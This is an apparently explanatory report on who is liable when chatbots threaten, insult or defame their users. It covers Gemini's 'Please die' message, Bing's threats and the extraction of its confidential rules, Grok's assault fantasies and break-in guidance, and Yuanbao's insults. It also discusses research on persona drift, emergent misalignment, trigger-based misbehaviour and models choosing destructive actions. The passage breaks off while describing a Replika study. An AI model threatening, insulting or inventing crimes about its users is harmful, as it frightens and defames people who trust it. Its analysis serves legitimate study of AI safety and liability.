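# Who answers for harm when a chatbot threatens, insults or defames its own user

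## What do chatbots say against their own users, and what kinds of legal claim are there?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text so that it can produce a plausible reply to almost anything a person types. The replies are usually civil, but occasionally the output (the text, images or speech a chatbot produces) threatens or insults the user, meaning the person in the conversation, or contains a damaging falsehood about that person. Whether anyone must pay for the harm is unsettled. Judges and legislators made the rules on threats, insults and damaged reputations with human speakers in mind. Nobody can usefully sue a chatbot, so a claim has to be against a company or person behind it. Most of the lawsuits so far are American.

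### "Please die"

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of aging adults, including retirement income and the prevention of elder abuse. After about 20 prompts, Tom's Hardware reported, Gemini produced a paragraph unrelated to his question. It opened with "This is for you, human. You and only you," called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please." The Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* dates the exchange to November 13, 2024.

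Reddy's sister Sumedha was next to him. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he said he was scared "for more than a day", and she said she panicked and wanted to throw all her devices out of the window. He had trouble sleeping in the following days and, in a second CBS News report, *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, spoke of "a sort of post-traumatic stress". Both siblings worried about how the same words would have affected someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm.

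Google said in a statement that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was one. It said the message broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The siblings thought "non-sensical" was far too mild. The word also fits badly, because every sentence of the message made sense and addressed its reader. Some people on Reddit suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot into producing the message. He denied doing anything to incite it, and Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about whether manipulation could cause such a response.

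Reddy also raised the question of liability and made two comparisons. He said there might be repercussions if one individual threatened another, and that if an electrical device starts a fire, the companies behind it "are held responsible". In the first comparison, the message is wrongful speech, and in the second it is a product failure. A lawyer would plead these as separate claims with separate evidence, and much of the legal argument about hostile output is about which comparison is better.

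### Other incidents, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early case involved the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got it to disclose what appeared to be its confidential operating rules and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it listed his public details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. He also posted output, which My Modern Met reproduced, that included the line "My rules are more important than not harming you". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded a harsher exchange in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before the messages vanished from the screen.

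In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft said most people would never run into the problem, but it still capped conversations, and a later Microsoft post put the limit at six turns.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, differs from the others because it also posts replies publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, X users prompted it to write violent assault fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis attorney and political commentator, and it did. Stancil counted hundreds of such posts, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). When one user asked how to break into his house, Grok listed tools to bring and used Stancil's posting habits to estimate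 when he would be asleep, according to Saeedy's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (2025) in the Wall Street Journal. Stancil then asked Grok why it was publishing things it had refused to publish two days earlier. Grok credited "Elon's recent tweaks" and suggested that, if this stung, he should "maybe reflect on why". Stancil was the user as well as the target in that exchange, but strangers had written the prompts for the fantasies.

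There are three explanations of the Grok episode. xAI's, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, is that a code update late on July 7 brought back "deprecated instructions" and stayed live for 16 hours. Musk's was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The third comes from the public log of Grok's governing instructions, where Saeedy also found a new line from July 6 saying that its responses should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI deleted that line on the night of July 8. The log is better evidence than Grok's own remark about "tweaks", which proves little because a chatbot's account of itself is just more output. The three explanations have very different implications for liability: the first describes a coding mistake, the second puts much of the blame on users, and the third points to a choice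 that somebody at the company made on a known date. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School raised the same issue in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), saying the bigger question was whether the rants came from mass prodding or from instructions that were flawed all along.

In January 2026, Yuanbao, a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent has built into its messaging app WeChat, insulted a user twice within two hours, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*. The user wanted help with computer code, and Yuanbao's replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" TechNode reported that several users had shared similar recordings. Tencent apologized and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", which it said had nothing to do with the user's behavior. Because many Chinese commenters believed that an irritated employee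 must have typed the replies, Tencent also searched its logs, and it found no sign of one. In February, on the eve of the Chinese New Year, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image. After several rounds of changes, it produced one with an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. TechNode reported that Tencent attributed this insult to abnormal outputs in conversations with many turns.

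A more recent clip is harder to judge. In October 2026 a TikTok user who goes by The Dreadful Studio showed himself answering an automated job interviewer in gibberish. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying*, the interviewer, an animated face with a synthetic voice, scowled, told him "This is an absolute waste of my time", and wondered aloud whether he was having a breakdown. In Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, the technology critic Mark Hurst concluded that companies now program their machines to show contempt, but he offers no evidence about the programming. The video can't show whether the system was instructed to play a stern recruiter or became irritable without its makers prompting it, so an applicant who wanted to sue would have to obtain the instructions to find out. The candidate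 was also baiting the machine, which can matter even when a system's makers intend it to stay polite. Researchers at Lancaster University found that ChatGPT sometimes answers sustained abuse with insults and threats, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026).

### Threats, insults, harassment and false claims

News reports tend to call all of this "threatening". Lawyers need finer distinctions, because each kind of output leads to a different claim.

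A threat is a statement that the speaker will do or bring about harm. Bing's output to Lazar comes closest, although it says "I can" rather than "I will". Gemini's message, despite the headlines, contains no such statement. It expresses contempt for the reader and urges him to die, so a claim that depended on proving a threat would fit it poorly. It also matters whether anyone could take the threat seriously. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk, because Bing could do so little in the world. That was a sensible answer in 2023 but would be less so for a chatbot that can send email or run programs on its own. In Stancil's case the danger came from people. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune, "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," but he was unnerved by the people who were asking it how to get into his home.

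An insult expresses contempt without asserting anything a court could check. "Jerk", "get lost" and "a stain on the universe" are all insults. The interviewer's remark that the candidate might "lack the capacity to speak English" is phrased as a factual statement, but in that setting most listeners would hear it as abuse.

Harassment is repeated conduct, so a single message, however vile, normally doesn't qualify. Two outbursts in two hours is a doubtful case. Hundreds of posts in a day are clearly enough in volume, but the Grok episode leaves open whose conduct the posts were, which is not usually in doubt with human harassers. One company did the same thing hundreds of times if the posts were its own conduct, but if Grok is a tool that its users control, hundreds of people each did something once or twice. Stancil plainly saw the posts as the company's conduct. In an MPR News report that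 the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said it was different to be the target when "the official product of the website" was producing the posts, and in a volume he could not keep up with.

A false claim of fact is a statement that evidence can disprove, for example that someone has a criminal record. Developers call such errors hallucinations when a model presents them as fact. None of the incidents above depended on one, but ChatGPT has falsely described a Norwegian user as a child murderer. The difference between a false claim of fact and an insult matters especially in the United States. In The Washington Post's article, Persily said that broad limits on hateful but lawful output would violate the constitutional right to free speech, but that a judge might well see merit in a claim that a developer is liable for defamatory output.

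Outside America, an insult alone can fall under a legal category. Chinese and German law, among others, recognize "personality rights", which protect a person's dignity as well as reputation and likeness. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has entries on both Yuanbao episodes. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* lists the January episode as psychological harm. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, on the February image, adds a violation of the man's personality rights. An AI system writes these labels and the OECD does not endorse them, so they don't indicate what a court would decide.

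Chatbot outputs also differ in who can read them. Millions of people on X could read Grok's posts about Stancil as soon as they appeared. Gemini's message appeared on one screen in Michigan and became famous only because Reddy's sister posted the conversation on Reddit, as TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports. According to Google's help pages, a Gemini chat becomes visible to others when the user creates a public link to it. So when a private chat reaches a wide audience, it is usually because the user shared it, which weakens any complaint that the company spread the words. Yet a target who doesn't share the output may end up with no proof. Lazar's evidence survived because he was recording his screen, and Stancil took screenshots before the company deleted the worst posts.

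### The parties

Up to four parties may have contributed to a hostile reply. The developer trains the underlying model, and the operator offers the chatbot to the public. One company may be both, as Google is for Gemini. Bing's chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI, so Microsoft was the operator and OpenAI the developer. The Star notes that Yuanbao has offered a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside Tencent's own, so two users of the same app may be dealing with different developers, depending on which model they choose. Where the difference between developer and operator doesn't matter, "vendor" refers to both.

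Some chatbots also play a persona, a character with a name and a manner. The operator may write the persona, as xAI did when it advertised Grok's "rebellious streak". On services such as Character.AI, users write characters for other people to talk to, and the author of a cruel character might be a teenager who has no money and doesn't know who is using it.

The user is the fourth party. In the Gemini case the user was only a victim, if Reddy's account is right, but the people who prompted Grok for fantasies about Stancil look more like culprits. Butler (2025), a law student, argues in *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* that suing the company is better than pursuing each user, since filters in the product stop the harm at its source. This argument is sound on prevention but weaker on fairness, because a company can reply that a determined crowd will get around most filters.

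Operators have less room to argue that a chatbot's words are not theirs. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy. The rulings only partly help a customer whom a chatbot insults, because they concern customers who relied on wrong information, and the insulted customer has not relied on anything.

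### The basic legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages, usually money, from whoever is responsible. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so who is liable for the same harm can differ from state to state.

To prove negligence, the tort of carelessness, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone), that the defendant failed to take those steps, and that the failure caused the harm. A company that calls an output "a low-probability anomaly" is in effect arguing that reasonable care would not have caught the problem. That argument is weaker for an incident in February if the company already knew of a similar one in January.

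Strict liability is liability without proof of fault, and it applies to some defective products. In Reddy's example of the burning appliance, the owner has to prove a defect and an injury, but the maker cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which partly reintroduces the question of whether the maker was careless.

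Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone other than its subject, that damages the subject's reputation. Lawyers call the communication "publication", and a single reader is enough. Words that are cruel but not false may fall under a narrower American tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct and severe suffering. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so people can also use it when a company's system produces falsehoods about them.

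Immunity is a rule that defeats a claim even if the claimant could prove everything else. The important one here is Section 230, a 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by others. It protects X when a human member posts a threat. It is much less clear whether it protects a company whose own model composed the threat, because it is not obvious who else provided the information.

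### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula. One company developed the model and another operates the chatbot. She is polite throughout, the chatbot has no special persona, and nobody else can see the conversation. Instead of repairing the formula, the chatbot replies that it knows where she works and will make her regret wasting its time. When she asks what this means, it sends ten messages insulting her intelligence and her worth. The last one falsely states that a court once convicted her of fraud. She sleeps badly for a week and sees a doctor.

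Each part of the exchange is weak as a legal claim for a different reason. The threat comes from a program that may have no means of carrying it out, and it is unclear whose intention a court should examine. The insults contain nothing false. The statement about fraud would be the most damaging if anyone believed it, but so far only the user has read it, and the user knows it is untrue.

These weak spots would change if she had sworn at the chatbot first, or had picked a character called "the brutal accountant" that a stranger wrote. They would also change if the operator had received forty similar complaints that month and left the chatbot running, or if a colleague sitting beside her, as Reddy's sister was beside him, had read the line about the conviction before she could close the window.

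## Why does a chatbot turn on the person using it?

A chatbot that threatens a polite user over a spreadsheet seems malicious, but the threat comes from the same process as every other reply.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The model learns these probabilities in pre-training, when the developer adjusts it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. That text includes feuds, threatening letters and the speeches of fictional villains, so a hostile reply is possible, though usually improbable. If harmless questions drew an abusive reply once in a million tries, testers would probably never see one, but a service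 answering a hundred million such questions a day would send about a hundred abusive replies.

After pre-training alone, a model will continue a bully's lines as readily as a doctor's, so developers post-train it, using sample conversations and ratings of its replies, to play one character, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as teaching the model many characters and post-training as selecting and refining one of them.

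Researchers can find traces of the other characters inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the pattern for the trait "evil" and found that it changed most in early pre-training, long before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. The study also sorted evil replies by motive. Bing's messages to von Hagen read like attacks on someone who had challenged the speaker, and the study found few replies of that kind.

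In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant character. They tested Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three models that anyone can download and inspect. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 different roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as its normal self. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each role, then subtracted the mean of all the roles from the mean for the normal assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Projecting a model's internal activity during a reply onto this axis shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

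### Long conversations

Microsoft and Tencent both blamed long conversations for their chatbots' outbursts. To study long conversations, Lu and colleagues ran 100 in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the user. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

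The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. The length of the conversation alone therefore doesn't explain the movement, and a model that has moved away from the assistant persona can return to it. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to bring it back.

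The same team tested whether leaving the assistant character leads to harm. They created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The farther the model had moved from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

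In the worst transcripts, the models reinforced users' delusions, encouraged isolation and, in one case, endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. They did so warmly, without insulting anyone. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the models' internal activity near its normal range, the models replied more carefully. This is good evidence that drift from that range caused the harm in those conversations, but only indirect evidence about what causes insults.

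A chatbot's behavior can drift over a long conversation, but not toward hostility in particular. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model. In mixed pairs, each model moved toward its partner, though Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly and GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. They also recount Anthropic's observation that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols.

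This research doesn't explain the Gemini message well. Reddy had sent about 20 prompts, but he was asking for homework help, and the tested models stayed stable during bounded tasks of that sort. It is at least as plausible that random sampling produced a rare bad response. The comparison is limited, however, because Lu and colleagues used simulated users and tested none of the most advanced models.

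### Instructions from the operator

An operator guides a model with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message and the user usually cannot see. An operator can ask for rudeness in a few words. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes a system prompt with instructions to "Treat the user like a bothersome nuisance" and to mock the user's reasoning. In one of the accompanying test questions, a user asks whether to empty an emergency fund to pay a medical bill.

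Lu and colleagues measured how far such instructions can override a model's training. They paired system prompts for dubious characters with harmful questions, making 1,100 pairs. The three models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of them. Without the characters, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%. A paragraph from the operator can therefore undo much of the developer's training. "Harmful" here mostly means helping with or promoting wrongdoing, so the figures don't show how often a rude persona would insult its user.

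The effect of a persona depends on the model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) assigned personas to several Chinese models and measured toxic statements about social groups. A dictator persona made Qwen and DeepSeek markedly more toxic than they were by default, but it barely changed Tencent's Hunyuan. An operator that switches models but keeps the same instructions may therefore get quite different behavior, which matters for an app like Yuanbao that has offered a choice of models.

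A chatbot with a kind persona can still harm its user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated users in crisis to test three Character.AI characters, called Bully, Friend and Therapist, and the companion app Replika. A trial counted as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five warning signs. Between 30% and 100% of trials reached that level at the "ideation" stage, and between 70% and 100% at the "planning" stage, depending on the simulated user and the chatbot. For two of the simulated users, all four chatbots reached 100% at the planning stage.

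Much of this harm comes from chatbots agreeing with their users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that 35.7% of Character.AI's replies in 1,586 exchanges were harmful, most often because the chatbot supported or mirrored a user in a dangerous state of mind. Open hostility accounted for less of the harm, so a vendor that tests only for insults would miss most of what these studies found.

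### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little more for a specific purpose. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in situations far outside that purpose, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as violent advice or praise of Nazi ideology, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 fine-tuned in the same way. Some answers endangered the user directly. When a user mentioned being bored, one fine-tuned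 model suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make the user "feel woozy".

Two control experiments help to explain the result. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same flawed code with a reason added, for example that the user wanted the flaws for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the implied intent matters more than the code. On this view, an assistant that quietly hands over dangerous code is a bad character, and training a model to do this strengthens that character as well as the coding habit.

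*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea. It identified a persona-related part of the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking this part during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the assistant character itself collapsed, and argues against a simple switch to a villain. On a questionnaire about moral values, ordinary models playing eight toxic characters scored low on care and fairness, but models fine-tuned on insecure code still scored high.

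*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as unresolved. It also cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when a different judge scored the same outputs, so the comparison with an unmodified model is more reliable than any single percentage.

A company's liability depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the problem. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically generated 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training material but induce one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as recommending self-harm. They showed 64 datasets to machine learning researchers, who predicted a behavior correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same datasets. A developer that has its staff read the data may in good faith find nothing wrong,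 but it will struggle to argue that no better check existed. Ye and colleagues also report a case outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in its released model Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset about business skills.

### Provocation and role-play

In the Lancaster study *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT transcripts of five filmed arguments about parking spaces, turn by turn, and asked for the most plausible next line from one of the people arguing. Nobody was insulting ChatGPT, which was in effect writing dialogue for an angry driver. News reports summarized the study as ChatGPT answering abuse with abuse, but it tested something narrower.

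The researchers scored each line by its insulting phrases, insulting words, use of "you" and length. ChatGPT's lines were about half a point milder than the real ones, and they used sarcasm and other indirect rudeness in 27% of turns, against 9% for the real ones. But ChatGPT's score rose by about 0.08 points with each turn, and it eventually wrote "I swear I'll key your fucking car". The paper's uncertainty range for the rise, 0.1 to 0.14, excludes the estimate and is probably a misprint. The experiment shows that hostile text makes the next line more hostile, as one would expect from a system that predicts continuations, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT retaliates when a user is rude to it.

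Evidence from real conversations is more reassuring. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments. The person trolled or was hostile in 21% of the conversations, for example by cursing at the chatbot, but the chatbots typically stayed calm.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes a possible mechanism for retaliation. The researchers found a pattern of activity in open models, which they call a pain direction, that responds when a conversation directs harm at the model. They then artificially strengthened the pattern or fine-tuned the model, and gave it a choice of buttons. Versions of Qwen 2.5 chose to delete the user's photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without the intervention. But the researchers produced these choices by altering the models, and didn't show that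 insults alone could have the same effect.

A user can also write the hostile character. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the user opened by telling Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice in that role. Several ordinary how-to questions brought it back toward the assistant character. When the user then asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

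In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) estimated that 0.9% of user messages mistreated the chatbot, counting attempts to override the model's rules as well as insults and threats. They audited 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. They searched about 1.5 million user messages for a list of abusive phrases and compared the results with labels from OpenAI's automatic moderation filter. The phrase search, the filter or both flagged about 5% of the messages. The 0.9% estimate comes from a narrower count, corrected for false alarms.

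Users' insults, threats and profanity became more frequent as conversations went on, rising from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Users were also hostile in 3.16% of messages that followed an apology from the model, compared with 1.66% of other messages. Zeng and colleagues don't claim that apologies cause abuse, and a difficult task could easily produce both, but the pattern fits users losing patience with a chatbot that keeps failing. Harassment also varied thirteenfold between models. Most of that difference was already present in the first message, before the model had replied, so a model that receives a lot of abuse may attract people who came to test it.

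The audit didn't measure hostility in the models' output, so it can't show how often abuse leads to a hostile reply or what share of hostile replies followed provocation. The conversations also come from a site where people compare models, so the rates may not apply to everyday use. In a sample of messages that the moderation filter flagged as harassment but the phrase list did not match, only 8.1% were directed at the model, while most asked it to write something toxic. A company that wants to prove a user abused its chatbot therefore needs the user's actual words, not just a moderation flag.

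### Why models invent facts about people

False statements about a user have a different cause, and they can appear in a friendly reply. A model answers from associations between names and other words that it learned in pre-training, not from a file on each person. For a head of state, thousands of texts contain the same facts, so the most probable continuation is usually true. For someone who appears online twice, or never, the model has learned almost no associations with the name, so it completes the answer with whatever usually follows in biographies, news stories or court reports. If the question resembles the start of a crime story, the model may continue with a crime involving that person.

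A model can be more likely to make false claims about a person when it has a little information about them than when it has none. It may merge two people who share a name. It can also attribute crimes to a court reporter because the reporter's name appears beside other people's offenses in many articles. Post-training can make such errors more likely if it rewards confident answers, because a guess then sometimes earns credit while "I don't know" never does.

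Some of Lu and colleagues' transcripts show how easily a model can invent a life story. They told Qwen that it was an economist and shifted its internal activity away from its usual assistant persona. When asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. When told it was a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Nobody had provided any of these details. A model can also invent a criminal conviction for a real person, as ChatGPT did when it called a Norwegian user a child murderer.

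Making a model hostile doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain direction in a mid-sized Qwen 2.5 model, it chose harmful buttons far more often but still answered 69% of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.5% before. The test covered only general knowledge in one older open model. It would be a poor guide to accuracy about private individuals, because the training text may not contain the correct answers.

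### What the cause means for fault, and what logs can prove

As with the rival explanations of the Grok episode, the cause determines whether a claim is about a mistake, a deliberate choice or what users did. If an abusive reply was a very rare random output, the dispute is over whether the company tested enough, or whether it must pay even though it was careful. If bad fine-tuning caused the reply, the issue is what checks the company ran before release. If the chatbot invented a criminal conviction, the issue is why it answered at all.

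The operator's instructions are the easiest cause to establish afterward. A dated copy of the system prompt shows what the operator told the model, as the public log of Grok's instructions did. A complete transcript, unlike a screenshot of the worst message, can settle whether the user provoked the chatbot or assigned it a role, and in what order things happened.

Drift is harder to prove because the transcript shows the conversation's length and topic but not the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues used open models, so they could measure that activity. With a closed model such as Gemini, only the developer can measure it, and only while it keeps the version that produced the reply. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the parking experiment used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, so outsiders cannot repeat even that test.

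To show that an abusive reply was a rare malfunction, someone has to run the same conversation many times, with the same model version, system prompt and settings, and count the abusive replies. One repeat without abuse is not enough, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Tencent's phrase "a low-probability anomaly" is fair if abuse appears once in a hundred thousand runs, but misleading if it appears once in twenty. Logs of other users' conversations can also show whether the company had seen the same thing before.

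An investigator cannot recognize the effects of fine-tuning from a chat log alone. They would need the training data and the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, to compare them as Betley and colleagues did. Even that comparison can miss the fault, because some of the models in that study misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. The user's exact words are therefore worth preserving even when they look irrelevant.

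When a chatbot makes a false statement about a person, a log that includes its search results can show whether it copied the statement from a web page. If it didn't, the model probably composed the statement itself, and the log won't show which training texts, if any, contributed to it.

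## How much does abuse from a machine hurt?

Reddy knew that he was talking to a program, but he still slept badly for days. An insult usually hurts because somebody means it, whereas a language model only calculates what text is likely to come next, so a user who understands this arguably has no reason to feel wounded. Stancil shrugged off Grok itself for much the same reason and worried about the people prompting it. Psychologists have tested whether knowing that they are dealing with a machine protects people, but mostly by excluding them, which is milder than abuse.

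### Exclusion by a computer

In Cyberball, a computer game that psychologists use to study exclusion, a participant plays catch with two or more other characters. Some participants get the ball as often as everyone else, while others get it once or twice at the start and never again. Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion* describes an online study from 2000 with 1,486 participants from 62 countries. After only a few minutes, the excluded players reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaning in their lives. They were also sad and angry.

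Cyberball players normally believe that other people control the other characters. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) removed this belief, hoping to find a form of exclusion too slight to bother anyone. In one study, they convinced some participants that a computer controlled the other players. Exclusion still lowered the same four scores, about as much as when participants thought real people were ignoring them. In another study, they also told some participants that the other players, whether human or computer, were following instructions. Exclusion was about as unpleasant even when participants thought a computer was following a script, with no intent behind it. The researchers concluded that people react automatically to the slightest hint of exclusion.

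*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) gives the best estimate of the effect's size. It combines 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants in total. On average, excluded players scored worse than included players by more than 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player felt worse than about 92% of included players. This estimate is for the game in general, not specifically for the version in which players know they face a computer.

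There is also reason to expect abuse from a machine to hurt less than abuse from a person. *Mobile Health Interventions* (Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma, 2019) reviewed experiments on social reactions to computers and found that these reactions are consistently detectable but small, and weaker than reactions to people. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 result, in which the computer hurt about as much as people did, but the review covers a wider range of reactions, including those to politeness and flattery. In one of its examples, a computer praised players' suggestions in a guessing game. Players who knew the praise was automatic and unrelated to their suggestions enjoyed it as much as players who thought it was sincere. Insults that people know to be automatic can presumably hurt too.

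In another experiment that Grekin and colleagues describe, people rated a computer's performance more generously when the computer itself asked for the rating. Afterward they denied having been polite to it. So when people insist that a machine can't affect them, that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) studied a situation closer to that of the TikTok user with the scowling interviewer. They interviewed participants online for a mock job and told them the interviewer was either a human or a computer. The label changed how participants responded to the interviewer but not the emotions they reported. This supports the 2004 result, though the study did not repeat the same test.

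A clear effect can still be mild. In *Ostracism via virtual chat room* (Donate, Marques and colleagues, 2017), 54 women spent about 50 minutes in a chat room with two partners they believed to be human, choosing questions to ask from a list. The included women received a question in 33% of the rounds and the excluded women in 15%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the excluded women rated the pain of the experience at only 2.29, compared with 1.26 for the included women. They were also angrier, at 1.61 against 1.08 on a seven-point scale, but the difference in sadness was not statistically significant. The Cyberball figure of 1.4 needs the same caution, because it measures how clearly two groups differ, not how much either group suffered.

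### Swearing and insults from robots

In *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) filmed a robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. After each accident, the robot said nothing, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. The researchers showed the videos to 76 students and then to 98 other American adults. Both groups rated the robot as warmer and more competent when it spoke, whether or not it swore.

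Swearing made both groups more uncomfortable. Among the students, most of this effect came from one oath with religious connotations, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers excluded that oath. Among the other adults, the effect remained. In a third study, a robot bumped into a table while handing gift bags to 52 people on a university campus. About a third reported discomfort whether the robot swore (35%) or stayed silent (33%), and 76% of those who heard it swear laughed. With only 17 or 18 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

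*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react when a robot insults them. In the experiment, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. On two of the rounds it lost, the robot cheated, swore, stretched its hand or told the player, "But you still suck at this game," depending on the player's group. Insulted players reacted visibly far more often than players who saw the robot stretch its hand. They showed amusement more often than players the robot had cheated, who were more often angry, confused or surprised.

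The published results of this experiment don't support the claim that insults leave lasting bad feelings, though Shippy and colleagues cite it as evidence for that. After the game, players judged the cheating robot less fair and less honest than the others, but they didn't rate the insulting robot lower in the same way. They even rated it more knowledgeable than the robot that only stretched its hand.

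So a remark can target the listener and still be funny. The robot's taunt was short and concerned a game of chance, and the robot repeated it word for word. In the middle of a student's coursework, Gemini sent him a long message calling him worthless and telling him to die. No language model composed the words in these experiments, and none of the robots threatened anyone, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people react to serious abuse from a chatbot.

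### What Replika's users reported

The evidence on harsher treatment comes from complaints by real users. Two studies examined Replika, a companion app presented as a caring friend or partner, which has more than 10 million registered users.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Replika's largest forum on Reddit. Many posts contained screenshots of conversations. Software extracted the text and used its position on the screen to tell the chatbot's messages from the user's. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

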